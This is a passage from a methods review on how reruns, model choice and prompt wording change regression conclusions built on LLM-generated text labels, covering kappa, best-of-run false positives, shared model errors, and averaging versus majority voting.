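The ratios themselves, however, were very stable. The rerun coefficient had the opposite sign from the benchmark in 7.6% of cases, and both this figure and the error rates are consistent with a correlation of about 0.97 between the ratios from different runs. The raw summary lengths correlated at only 0.66. This is probably because the summaries were all of roughly similar length, while the MD&As could run from 500 to 50,000 words, so most of the variation in the ratio comes from the length of the MD&A, which is the same in every run. A study that used summary length alone would have a much noisier variable.

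The simulation cannot reproduce two kinds of error. It treats one run as the truth, so the model has no persistent error. It also takes each length from a randomly chosen run, so a shift that affected one whole run is spread thinly across all the synthetic runs.

In the simulation, rerunning the model changes the coefficient by only a small fraction of its standard error if the measure correlates at 0.97 between runs and its noise is independent across texts.

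### How often two runs disagree about significance

The same reasoning extends to class labels and to effects of other sizes. When a relationship is weak, the t-statistic is roughly the square root of the number of texts times the correlation between the labels and the outcome. Two runs share the same texts and the same outcome and differ only in their labels. For yes-or-no labels with independent noise, the correlation between their t-statistics is therefore

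$$\text{Corr}(t_1, t_2) \approx \text{Corr}(L_1, L_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(L)} = \kappa$$

The probability that two runs fall on different sides of the significance threshold depends on kappa and on the chance that any one run gives a significant result. If that chance is 50%, the probability is $\arccos(\kappa)/\pi$.

| Chance that one run is significant | Two runs disagree, kappa 0.97 | Kappa 0.86 | Kappa 0.775 |
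|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no true effect) | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| 80% | 5% | 12% | 15% |

The first two kappas are GPT-4o-mini's on forward-looking sentences and on central-bank statements, and the third comes from the worked example. Wang and Wang's simulation falls just below the first row, in the 0.97 column, where the two verdicts differ least often. With the same noise but a barely detectable effect, the verdicts would have differed about three times as often.

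The table does not include the number of texts because a larger sample reduces the coefficient's variation between runs and its standard error in the same proportion. But a larger sample also moves the expected t-statistic of a real effect further from the significance threshold. An effect with an expected t-statistic of 2 in 1,000 texts has one of about 6.3 in 10,000, which no plausible amount of independent noise would make insignificant. Significance is therefore most likely to change between runs in a small study of a weak effect, and very unlikely to change in a large study of a strong one.

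### News sentiment and portfolio returns

An early experiment looked more worrying. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Volatility*, Yu (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo and the small open-weight LLaMA2-7B, both long obsolete, label 216,737 news headlines about S&P 500 companies as positive, neutral or negative. Yu ran each setting three times and used the labels for a simulated trading strategy from October 2021 to September 2023. Every day, the strategy bought stocks whose news was better than the recent average for all stocks and bet against those whose news was worse.

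The table gives the average of the three runs and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across them. The Sharpe ratio is the return relative to its volatility.

| Model | Temperature | Total return (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0 | 8.51 ± 0.25 | 1.41 ± 0.04 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.25 | 8.22 ± 1.19 | 1.48 ± 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.5 | 7.92 ± 2.64 | 1.38 ± 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 8.82 ± 2.72 | 1.46 ± 0.45 |
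| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 6.13 ± 0.88 | 1.12 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 7.53 ± 0.84 | 1.45 ± 0.17 |

Yu stresses that at the high temperature, the best run returned 11% and the worst 5%. Judging by the standard deviations, both must be runs of LLaMA2-7B. At temperature zero, the same model's returns barely varied between runs. GPT-3.5-turbo's returns varied about as much at zero as at 1, though three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

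Whether such differences matter depends on their size relative to the uncertainty that the strategy would have even with perfect labels. Stock returns are so volatile that an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from two years of data has a standard error of about 0.7. The variation between GPT-3.5-turbo's runs at temperature zero is 0.13, less than a fifth of that standard error, which is almost exactly the proportion that labels with a kappa of 0.97 would produce in a regression. For LLaMA2-7B at a temperature of 1, the variation is more than three fifths of the standard error. Yu's low-temperature results are therefore closer to Wang and Wang's simulation than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

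An annual report has dozens of sentences whose labels can be averaged, but Yu had fewer than one headline per stock per trading day, so a stock's score often depended on a single label. Noise in those labels could cancel only across stocks and days.

Differences between runs have even less chance to cancel out when an investor asks a model directly for stocks and follows a single answer, because the stocks they buy depend on that one run. In *Multifaceted variability in LLM-driven stock recommendations*, Chon, Kim and Kim (2025) repeatedly sent ChatGPT and Claude identical requests for recommendations and found statistically significant variation in the answers.

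### Reruns over several months

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) ran the tests that most closely resemble an attempt to replicate a published study. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the three researchers had the same model repeat the same labeling tasks over several months. In a separate test, they repeated one task many times and averaged the output. The results varied substantially in both tests, with important effects on downstream estimates and their significance. The exception was an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own machine, which varied less than a pool of human crowd workers.

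This contradicts Wang and Wang less than it seems to. The kappa formula assumes that labels vary independently, and the simulation's synthetic runs are built that way, but changes on the provider's side over several months can move many labels together. The local Llama model's stability fits this explanation, because nobody could update the model between runs. The stability doesn't prove the explanation, since running a model locally also removes variation from other customers' requests.

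Coqueret and colleagues also used labels in regressions, in their case the sentiment of corporate filings. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible with models that run on a company's servers. The simulation is also compatible with this conclusion, because two runs can differ in hundreds of labels and still give nearly the same coefficient. Whether that counts as a failed replication depends on whether the replicator expects identical output or only a similar coefficient.

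### Another model instead of another run

Coefficients change much more when a different model produces the labels. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures, using the same instructions. The models were inexpensive ones available in November 2025, run at temperature zero. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52. It was highest for sentiment (0.85) and much lower for most other measures, such as integrity, a dimension of corporate culture (0.32).

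They then regressed the stock return around the earnings announcement on each model's scores, using the same calls and controls each time. For sentiment and uncertainty, the sign of the coefficient and whether it was significant were the same for all seven models, but its size varied by up to 60%. For other measures, the choice of model could change the sign, the significance or both.

The breakdown of the variance helps explain this. On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33% came from some models scoring every call higher than other models did, which only moves the intercept in a regression that uses one model throughout. The remaining 32% came from models responding differently to particular calls, which can change a slope. Because there is only one score per model and call, this last part also includes run-level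 noise, but the high agreement between repeated runs in other studies suggests that noise accounts for little of it. For sentiment, differences between calls that the models agreed on made up 74% of the variation.

Unclear definitions are only one source of the disagreement. For one measure, the prompt listed exactly which kinds of specific words to count (names, dates, amounts of money and so on) and defined the score as that count divided by the length of the text. The models agreed less on this than on any other measure, with a correlation of 0.23. Boustanifar and Mansouri also found that newer and more capable models disagreed less, but still substantially.

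Other data show the same sensitivity. Ludwig and colleagues labeled financial news headlines from 2019 as positive or negative and related the labels to stock returns. Many combinations of prompt and model gave estimates that differed in both size and sign. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models rated how exposed each occupation's tasks are to AI, and their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. When the study used these ratings to compare changes over time in more and less exposed groups, the coefficients for individual workers differed by a factor of 2.4 depending on the model. The estimate for counties was negative and significant with one model's ratings and positive but insignificant with another's.

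A switch from significant to insignificant can look more dramatic than it is, since the two estimates may still be statistically compatible. It is harder to dismiss coefficients that differ by a factor of 2.4. Rerunning a single model would not have revealed either difference.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Researchers who look at several runs and report the best one, a practice called G-hacking, produce extra false positives even when the noise is independent. Wang and Wang point out that the randomness of language models gives these researchers plausible deniability, and that selective reporting may be harder to detect than ordinary p-hacking. They consider the risk low because repeated runs agree closely, particularly in classification and sentiment analysis.

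Their simulation compares runs one at a time and never picks a winner, so it cannot give the false positive rate under selection. That rate follows from the correlation between t-statistics. If the label has no true relationship with the outcome, the t-statistic from run $r$ is approximately

$$t_r = \sqrt{\kappa}\,A + \sqrt{1-\kappa}\,e_r$$

where $A$ is a standard normal variable that all runs share, because they use the same texts and outcomes, and $e_r$ is an independent standard normal variable for each run. For a given value of $A$, the chance that one run is insignificant is

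$$q(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96-\sqrt{\kappa}A}{\sqrt{1-\kappa}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96-\sqrt{\kappa}A}{\sqrt{1-\kappa}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that at least one of $R$ runs is significant is then $1 - E[q(A)^R]$, averaged over all values of $A$.

| Runs to choose from | False positives, kappa 0.97 | Kappa 0.86 | Kappa 0.775 |
|---|---|---|---|
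| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 15% | 18% |
| 50 | 11% | 24% | 32% |

Wang and Wang are right that the overlap between runs limits false positives, since ten independent datasets would produce at least one 40% of the time. But even at a kappa of 0.97, choosing the best of ten runs raises the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 9%, and at 0.86 it almost triples the rate. These figures count a significant coefficient in either direction as a false positive. If the researcher reports only results with the sign the hypothesis predicts, both the 5% and the higher rates fall by half.

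For the central-bank labels, 15% is probably too high. In a regression on a five-step score, a move to the neighboring category is only a small change, so the correlation between runs is probably higher than the kappa of 0.86. Shifts that affect whole runs push the figure up, because they give the researcher more varied results to choose from.

Controls that explain much of the label's variance also raise the false positive rate. If kappa is 0.97 and the controls explain 70% of that variance, what remains correlates at only 0.90 between runs, and picking the best of ten runs gives a false positive 13% of the time. Averaging many labels per company lowers the rate. In the earlier example of companies with 57 sentences each, averaging raised the stable share of the variance from 0.775 to 0.92, which lowers the false positive rate for the best of ten runs from 18% to about 12%.

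The best of ten runs has a t-statistic about $1.54\sqrt{1-\kappa}$ higher than the average run's. That is 0.27 at a kappa of 0.97, 0.58 at 0.86 and 0.73 at 0.775. If the typical run gives 1.8, a researcher can easily find one above 1.96, but if it gives 0.5, there is almost no chance of that at a kappa of 0.97. A published t-statistic of 4 is therefore very unlikely to be significant only because of the choice of run, but one of 2.0 might be.

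Changing the model or the prompt gives a researcher more room to pick a favorable result than rerunning does. If seven models produced scores that all correlated at 0.52, the average among Boustanifar and Mansouri's models, a researcher who tried all seven would find a false positive about 22% of the time. If ten prompts produced labels that correlated at 0.43, the average alpha between Reiss's ten prompts, a researcher who chose the best of the ten would find a false positive 31% of the time. Wang and Wang are therefore right that reruns of a consistent model are a comparatively weak tool for G-hacking, but a dishonest researcher could switch models or prompts instead.

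This can happen without bad intentions. A researcher may fix a formatting error in the prompt, rerun the labelling and keep the second version because the results look more sensible. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that researchers are not expected to report every prompt they tried, which leaves room for both honest error and selective reporting. A repeatable set-up doesn't prevent either. With a local model and a fixed seed, anyone can reproduce the reported labels exactly, even if the researcher picked the seed because it gave a significant coefficient.

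## Errors that stay the same in every run

Runs can agree perfectly even when the labels are wrong. Kappa between runs is calculated only from the model's labels, so a model could mislabel every text in a collection and still have a kappa of 1.

Repeated runs reveal a mistake only if the model sometimes avoids it. If a model mislabels a sentence with probability 0.6, two runs give it different labels 48% of the time. If the probability is 0.98, the labels differ only 4% of the time, the same rate as for a sentence that the model labels correctly with probability 0.98.

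### How many mistakes are consistent

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) counted the consistent mistakes of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about finance. Most of the questions came from professional exams, so the correct answers were known. For each question, they compared each model's original answer with its answers to three altered versions. They used ten kinds of alteration, including paraphrases, translations, irrelevant extra text and reordered answer options. They scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1 and called the answers consistent if the score was at least 0.8.

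| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, but 60% of all the wrong answers were consistent. A researcher who kept only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. In more than three quarters of the consistent mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

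The 60% comes from exam questions with altered wording, not labels from repeated runs, so it may not apply to annotation. But rerunning an identical prompt changes less than rewording it, so it would probably catch even fewer mistakes.

Asking a second model helps less than one might expect, because the two models tend to get the same items wrong. Of the 4,264 items both models answered, both got 282 wrong, compared with about 45 if their mistakes had been unrelated.

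It is therefore useful to split the persistent error $d_i$ into two parts. For text $i$ and a particular combination $m$ of model and prompt,

$$d_{im} = a_i + b_{im}$$

where $a_i$ is the average error across all reasonable combinations and $b_{im}$ is the part specific to one of them. Repeating the run reveals neither part. Switching to another model or prompt reveals differences in $b_{im}$, but only a comparison with correct labels can reveal $a_i$.

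### Reruns compared with other models and prompts

Camuffo and colleagues recommend checking reliability separately across models, prompts and repeated runs of the same model and prompt. Studies that make more than one of these comparisons on the same texts usually find much higher agreement between repeated runs than between models or prompts. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for four of these studies.

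| Study | Same model and prompt, run again | Different model or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) | 0.99 | 0.80 between two models |
| *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) | close to 1 | about 0.61 between models |
| *Who Writes the Codebook?* | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.66 to 0.72 between models |
| Reiss | above 0.9 | 0.43 between versions of the instructions |

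The empathy study labeled 1,000 texts twice with a Llama model and compared the labels with those of a GPT model. Switching models caused roughly twenty times as much disagreement as rerunning the same model (0.20 versus 0.01), if the disagreement expected by chance is about the same in both comparisons.

The gap is sometimes smaller. The near-perfect figure in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, which tests how mentions of parties affect labels, is for Llama models, and the ChatGPT models were less consistent across runs. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, labels from repeated runs of the least consistent models differed nearly as much as labels from different models.

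### Wording and order

Rewording a prompt can change the labels even if it still asks for the same thing. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts for one task, ten formal and ten conversational. The task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Liu kept the categories and formatting the same and set the temperature to zero.

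GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and a small Llama model's ranged from 39% to 76%. These ranges are too wide to be due to chance, because with 500 questions the standard error of each accuracy is about two percentage points. GPT-4o mini must have given different labels to at least 131 of the 500 questions under its best and worst prompts.

The best prompt told the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer expected. The worst asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. A researcher might have written either prompt, and would have got much the same labels each time they ran the one they chose. Neither prompt defines the categories, which probably made the wording matter more. Both models are old and fairly small, so Liu's ranges may be wider than those of current models.

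Liu also tested the prompts on 1,200 political statements, which the models rated on a six-step scale of truthfulness, and found much less variation. Liu attributes this to the task, because checking a fact relies on knowledge and leaves less room for interpretation. But some of the apparent stability comes from a change to a more lenient measure of agreement. On graded scales, Liu counts a near miss as partial agreement, so two sets of random ratings would score about 0.61, compared with 0.17 if only exact matches counted.

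According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the order in which a prompt lists the categories can also change the labels, as can the prompt's length, how specific it is and the role it gives the model. They suggest randomizing the order when replicating a study. This will expose labels that depend on the order, but not mistakes that stay the same in any order. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the answer options, every consistent mistake was the same wrong answer in all versions.

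### Thirty-seven tasks and 2,361 hypotheses

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how the choice of model and prompt affects statistical conclusions. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey responses, all with existing human labels. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They set the temperature to zero and varied only the model and the prompt, so random variation between runs has almost no effect on their results.

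Each of their 2,361 hypotheses compares how often a label occurs in two groups of texts. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. For every hypothesis, the researchers ran a logistic regression of the label on group membership, first with the human labels and then with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They distinguish four kinds of error:

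| Error | Result with human labels | Result with the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | not significant | significant | 26% | 26% |
| Type II | significant | not significant | 32% | 59% |
| Type S | significant | significant with the opposite sign | 4% | 16% |
| Type M | significant | significant with the same sign but a different size | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average |

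The Type I rate is a share of the hypotheses that were not significant with human labels, while the Type II and Type S rates are shares of the hypotheses that were significant. Baumann and colleagues calculate an overall rate of wrong conclusions by adding these three rates and dividing by two, which gives both groups of hypotheses equal weight. This overall rate is 31% for GPT-4o, the best model in the test, and 50% for Llama-3.2-1B, the worst. Several open-weight models with 32 to 72 billion parameters came within a percentage point of GPT-4o.

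For comparison, two runs of one model with a kappa of 0.97 give different significance results at most 8% of the time, even when the effect is barely detectable.

The Type I error rate is the clearest sign that the errors are systematic. In cases where human labels gave no significant result, GPT-4o's labels gave one 26% of the time. Completely random labels did so 8% of the time, because random errors are unrelated to the groups. A model with some skill can only exceed the random-label rate this clearly if its labels differ between the groups in ways that the human labels do not.

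Not every such difference is the model's mistake. In more than a third of the tasks, each text had only one reference label, so the human labels also contain errors, and a model may have found real differences that those errors hid. Many disagreements also occurred when the p-value with human labels was near the 0.05 threshold. When it was just above 0.05, the Type I rate approached 70%. But error rates remained high even when the human result was far from the threshold.

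The choice of hypotheses may also have raised the rates. About half compare texts that contain a certain keyword, such as "Trump", with texts that don't. The keyword is part of the model's input, so it may influence the label. If texts are instead grouped by something outside the input, such as a company's later earnings, the grouping variable can't directly influence the label, although the text may still contain clues about it.

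The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models when labeling ideology or how texts frame an issue. The rate was generally lower where the models labeled more accurately, but in one task half of the conclusions were wrong despite a weighted F1 score of 0.93.

Weighted F1 averages the scores of the categories in proportion to their size, so it can be high even when the labels are useless for studying a rare category. Suppose 5% of texts are truly "yes" and a model answers "no" every time. Its F1 score is 0.974 for "no" and 0 for "yes", and the weighted average is 0.93. With these labels, a regression would never find a difference between groups. The Type I rate would be zero, the Type II rate 100% and the overall rate of wrong conclusions 50%. The real labels in that task may not have looked like this.

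Baumann and colleagues also examined which features of a test predict a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt included examples or more detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. This is compatible with Liu's results, because a change of wording may correct the conclusion in one task and make it wrong in another, so that no style of prompt is safer on average.

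Researchers who want a particular result can exploit this variation by choosing the model and prompt that produce it. For 94% of hypotheses that were not significant with human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. High figures are to be expected, because 18 models with at least five prompts each gave at least 90 combinations to choose from.

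The results for the seven best models matter more, because a reviewer would accept any of these models. With at least 35 combinations, a researcher could still produce a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses. With 35 independent datasets, the chance of at least one false positive would be 83%. The overlap between the models' labels, which all describe the same texts, therefore gives little protection against false positives.

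### Coefficients that change sign

Newer models than the ones Baumann and colleagues tested can also reverse a result. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took three political science datasets in which people had labeled every text. They ran the same regression with the human labels and with labels from ten combinations of model and prompt, using GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and prompts with and without examples. They also trained RoBERTa, a BERT-type classifier, on the human labels.

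The clearest sign reversal came from a dataset of legislators' tweets, originally labeled by Ballard and colleagues. The regression relates incivility to the legislator's party, chamber and gender. With the human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, so their tweets were less often uncivil. With the language models' labels, it was positive for all ten combinations and significant for eight. With the labels from Mistral with examples, the coefficient was 23 percentage points too high, while the 95% interval around the human-coded estimate was about 8 points wide. RoBERTa's labels gave nearly the same coefficient as the human ones.

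A modest difference in error rates can cause a reversal like this. Suppose 30% of Democrats' tweets and 26% of Republicans' tweets are truly uncivil. A model correctly flags all of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the Democrats' civil tweets and 15% of the Republicans'. The measured shares are then 33.5% and 37.1%, so the Republicans' share appears 3.6 points higher than the Democrats' when it is actually 4 points lower.

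Using several language models would not have exposed the problem, because all ten coefficients were wrong in the same direction. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured how much the models' mistakes overlap by dividing the number of tweets that both models in a pair mislabeled by the number that at least one mislabeled. For the five best combinations, this share averaged 0.52; it would have been 0.13 if the mistakes were unrelated. All five mislabeled 298 of the roughly 2,900 tweets, and RoBERTa labeled 182 of those correctly. In the notation above, much of the language models' error belongs to the shared part, $a_i$. RoBERTa learned the category from the coders' decisions instead of a prompt, which may be why it made different mistakes.

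The second dataset, from Trubowitz and Watanabe, contains articles labeled for whether they convey a political threat, and the regression estimates how the share of articles conveying a threat changes over time. The coefficient from GPT-5.5 with examples was close to the human benchmark. The coefficients from Mistral and Llama overestimated the change, the one from GPT-5.5-mini with examples underestimated it, and the one from RoBERTa was slightly high but within the benchmark's confidence interval.

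Higher accuracy again did not reliably bring the coefficient closer to the benchmark. Each of the five best language-model combinations, including GPT-5.5 with examples, missed at least 54% of the articles that the coders marked as a clear threat. RoBERTa missed only 26%, but its coefficient was further from the benchmark than GPT-5.5's.

The third dataset is Foy-Sutherland's campaign advertisements, and the regression tests whether incumbents run more negative ads. All models did fairly well in every category. RoBERTa and the best language models gave coefficients close to the benchmark, while others overstated the effect. There was no reversal like the one for the tweets.

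*Benchmark Illusion* presents two more reanalyses, each with eight models. The models ran at temperature zero on the researchers' own hardware, with extra settings for repeatability, so a rerun should return the same labels.

One reanalysis used a trial in 30 American elementary schools that tested whether lessons on science and social studies improve children's writing. When human graders scored the social studies essays, the effect was 0.44. When models scored them, the effect was positive and significant every time, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the original effect, although its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones and the best-correlated model reached 0.73.

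The other replication is of a study of Russian state television, which found that news reports mention Russian officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. The original difference was about 0.24. Two of the eight models gave a difference with the opposite sign, while others reproduced the finding. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, whose estimates had opposite signs, gave different labels to half of the news fragments.

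These cases could be unusual, but a broader project found similar problems. Yang (2025), a coauthor of *Benchmark Illusion*, reports that a large re-annotation of political science data often changed the original studies' conclusions. *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a summary of that work, reports that the project covered 14 published studies and that in 37% of cases the models' labels led to a coefficient with a different sign or significance from the original. Some of the original labels came from automatic classifiers, so the original conclusion was not always the correct one.

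### Measures without a correct answer

Sometimes there is no correct label to show which model is right. One example is ratings of occupations' exposure to AI, which economists use to study how AI affects employment. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, reports agreement between models as low as 57%, in addition to the 3.6-fold gap in average exposure.

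The gap can be even wider for individual occupations. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. One of the paper's authors writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that between 14% and 51% of occupations counted as highly exposed, depending on the model.

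A difference in the general level of the ratings need not matter to a regression, but differences in their spread and ranking do. If one model's ratings are twice as spread out as another's but rank the occupations identically, the coefficient per point of exposure is half as large. Differences in spread may therefore explain part of the 2.4-fold range in the coefficients for individual workers. They cannot explain why the county-level estimate changed sign, so the models must also rank the occupations differently.

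The Financial Times reports that the original GPT-4 ratings imply a weak negative effect of AI on employment, while Gemini's imply a weak positive one. Yin and her coauthors also object to the method itself. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes them as calling it "circular", since the models are rating their own abilities.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) repeats an exposure rating with nine models and tests whether the ratings are related to workers' sex, age, ethnicity and education after controlling for their occupation and tasks. The relationship is significant at the 5% level with seven of the nine models, but it is tiny with all of them, explaining at most 1% of the remaining variation. The choice of model therefore affects whether the relationship is statistically significant, but not the conclusion that these characteristics hardly matter.

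### Tasks on which models and people agree

For some tasks, such as labeling the campaign advertisements, the choice of model makes little difference. The same is true of the sentiment of earnings calls, for which Boustanifar and Mansouri's seven models gave coefficients of the same sign. Yang reports that on tasks where models agree more with each other, they also tend to agree more with the original labels. *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, another summary of the same project, adds that agreement was high where the text contained explicit evidence for a category and low where the annotator had to infer it.

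Human coders also disagree with each other, so a difference between a model and one set of human labels is not always the model's error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 13 models with three doctoral students on tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts per study. The models and students received the same written instructions, and the students did not discuss difficult cases.

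The students agreed most on seven tasks, with an average alpha of 0.61, and on these tasks all models but the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. For emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, the students agreed no better than chance. A researcher who treated any one student's labels as correct would have blamed the models for disagreements that the students had among themselves.

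The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that people disagreed on. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, two randomly chosen models disagreed on 7.5% of the texts on which the students were unanimous and on 25% of those on which the students disagreed. In a small test with two of the studies, subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models labeled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labeled differently. Disagreement between models can therefore help a researcher find ambiguous texts, even though agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label.

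The study probably understates how reliable human coding can be. The students had no training or practice round, and their instructions were based only on the descriptions in the published articles. GPT-5.5 helped write those instructions, which may also have made them easier for language models to follow. Even if a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, its bias may differ from theirs, because it may still make most of its mistakes on one party's tweets.

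Clearer instructions can reduce the disagreement for both people and models. The three researchers rewrote their instructions for one of the 14 tasks, which was to identify passages about an adversary's domestic politics. They made the definitions more precise, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between several recent models and the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

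## What repeating the run and combining labels can repair

Researchers who label every text several times still need a single value per text for the regression. They can code the labels as numbers and average them, or keep the most common label, which is a majority vote. Both methods give the same value for a text that gets the same label in every run, but not for an ambiguous one. The model labels the sentence about restructuring costs "positive" in 60% of runs, so the average of its labels approaches 0.6 as the researcher adds runs. A majority vote comes out "positive" 68% of the time with five runs, 85% of the time with 25, and practically always with several hundred.

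The average therefore estimates how likely the model is to return a label, and the vote estimates which label is most likely. In a collection of 100 such sentences, the averages add up to about 60 positive sentences, while votes over many runs would count nearly all 100 as positive.

Neither number is right if the sentences really support both readings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes bounds for this case. In its worked example, 30% of texts are clearly "yes" and 10% are ambiguous, so the share of "yes" texts lies between 30% (if every ambiguous text counts as "no") and 40% (if every one counts as "yes"). The study uses disagreement between models as a proxy for ambiguity to estimate these bounds without reading the whole collection.

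### Averaging

Averaging $R$ runs divides the variance of independent run-level noise by $R$ and leaves the stable differences between texts as they are. If a single label has total variance $V$, the stable part is $\kappa V$ and the noise is $(1-\kappa)V$. The stable share of the variance of an average is then

$$\frac{\kappa V}{\kappa V + (1-\kappa)V/R} = \frac{R\kappa}{1+(R-1)\kappa}$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

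| Runs averaged | Kappa 0.775 | Kappa 0.86 | Kappa 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The same number is the attenuation factor when the label is a predictor. In the worked example (kappa 0.775), the coefficient on good news is 1.55 percentage points with labels from one run, 1.89 points with the average of five runs, and 2 points with the average of many runs.

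More runs bring the coefficient closer to 2 points, but not necessarily closer to the truth. In the version of the example where half of the ambiguous texts are truly "yes", the coefficient is 17% too small with one run, 1.5% too large with five, and about 7% too large with a thousand. The result with five runs is nearly right only because the remaining noise happens to offset the error that more runs don't remove.

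Wang and Wang averaged the lengths of GPT-4o-mini's summaries of company reports across repeated runs. The lengths correlated at 0.65 to 0.7 between single runs and at about 0.9 between averages of five runs, close to the 0.90 to 0.92 that the formula gives. In their regression simulation, averaging three runs raised the share of matching conclusions about significance from 97.35% to 98.49%.

Two runs are enough to remove the attenuation completely if the researcher uses one of them as an instrument for the other:

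$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y, L_2)}{\text{Cov}(L_1, L_2)} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,p)}{\text{Var}(p)}$$

The noise in the two runs is unrelated, so it drops out of the denominator and leaves the coefficient on the average label, though with a larger standard error. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) traces the idea to experiments that researchers repeat several times, and states that it works only if the errors in the first measurement are independent of those in the later ones. Run-level noise usually meets this condition, but persistent error never does, because it is the same in both runs.

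*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) instead uses one model's occupation scores as an instrument for a different model's scores in a wage regression. This can also remove errors specific to one model, but only if the two models' errors are unrelated.

### Voting

A majority vote across runs removes most of the model's occasional errors. In the worked example, the model labels a clear "yes" text wrongly in 5% of runs, but a five-run vote does so only 0.1% of the time. Two sets of five-run votes disagree on 5% of texts, down from 10% for single runs. Nearly all of the remaining disagreement comes from the ambiguous texts, which are equally likely to get either label however many runs the researcher adds. Kappa between two sets of votes is therefore 0.89 and can't go much higher, whereas the reliability of an average approaches 1 with more runs.

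Voting can still be the better choice when the label is the outcome. With five-run votes, the estimated difference between large and small companies is 8.9 percentage points instead of 8.3, closer to the true 10, because voting corrects the model's occasional errors on clear texts. When the label is a predictor, voting gives a coefficient that is 11% too small, which is much less accurate than using the five-run average. Both results depend on the model's usual label being right for every clear text.

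*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) made a similar comparison with real data. Three models gave a probability for every category, and the regressions used either these probabilities or only the most probable category as the outcome. The probabilities came from a single response rather than repeated runs, but they preserve the same information about doubtful cases that an average does. They gave more accurate coefficients in only five of nine comparisons. After Wang and Li corrected the estimates with a hand-coded sample, the probabilities did better in all nine, with errors 3% to 21% smaller.

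### Three to five runs

Wang and Wang tested majority voting on the central-bank sentences whose labels had differed between runs. They drew 2 to 20 of their 50 runs at random and gave each sentence the majority label, breaking ties by the median on the dovish-to-hawkish scale. They repeated this to get 50 sets of combined labels, then calculated the share of sets that gave a sentence its most common label. For GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 82% with single runs to 91% with three to five runs, and then only to 95.5% with 20. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the corresponding shares were 86%, 94% and 98%.

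The figures for 20 runs are somewhat too high, because two sets of 20 drawn from the same 50 runs share about eight runs. With five runs, the overlap is small. Reiss found a similar gain from taking the majority vote of ten runs. Alpha between labels produced at temperatures of 0.25 and 1 was 0.75 for single runs and 0.91 for majority votes. But even with majority votes, labels from the "rate" and "classify" versions of the instructions did not agree reliably.

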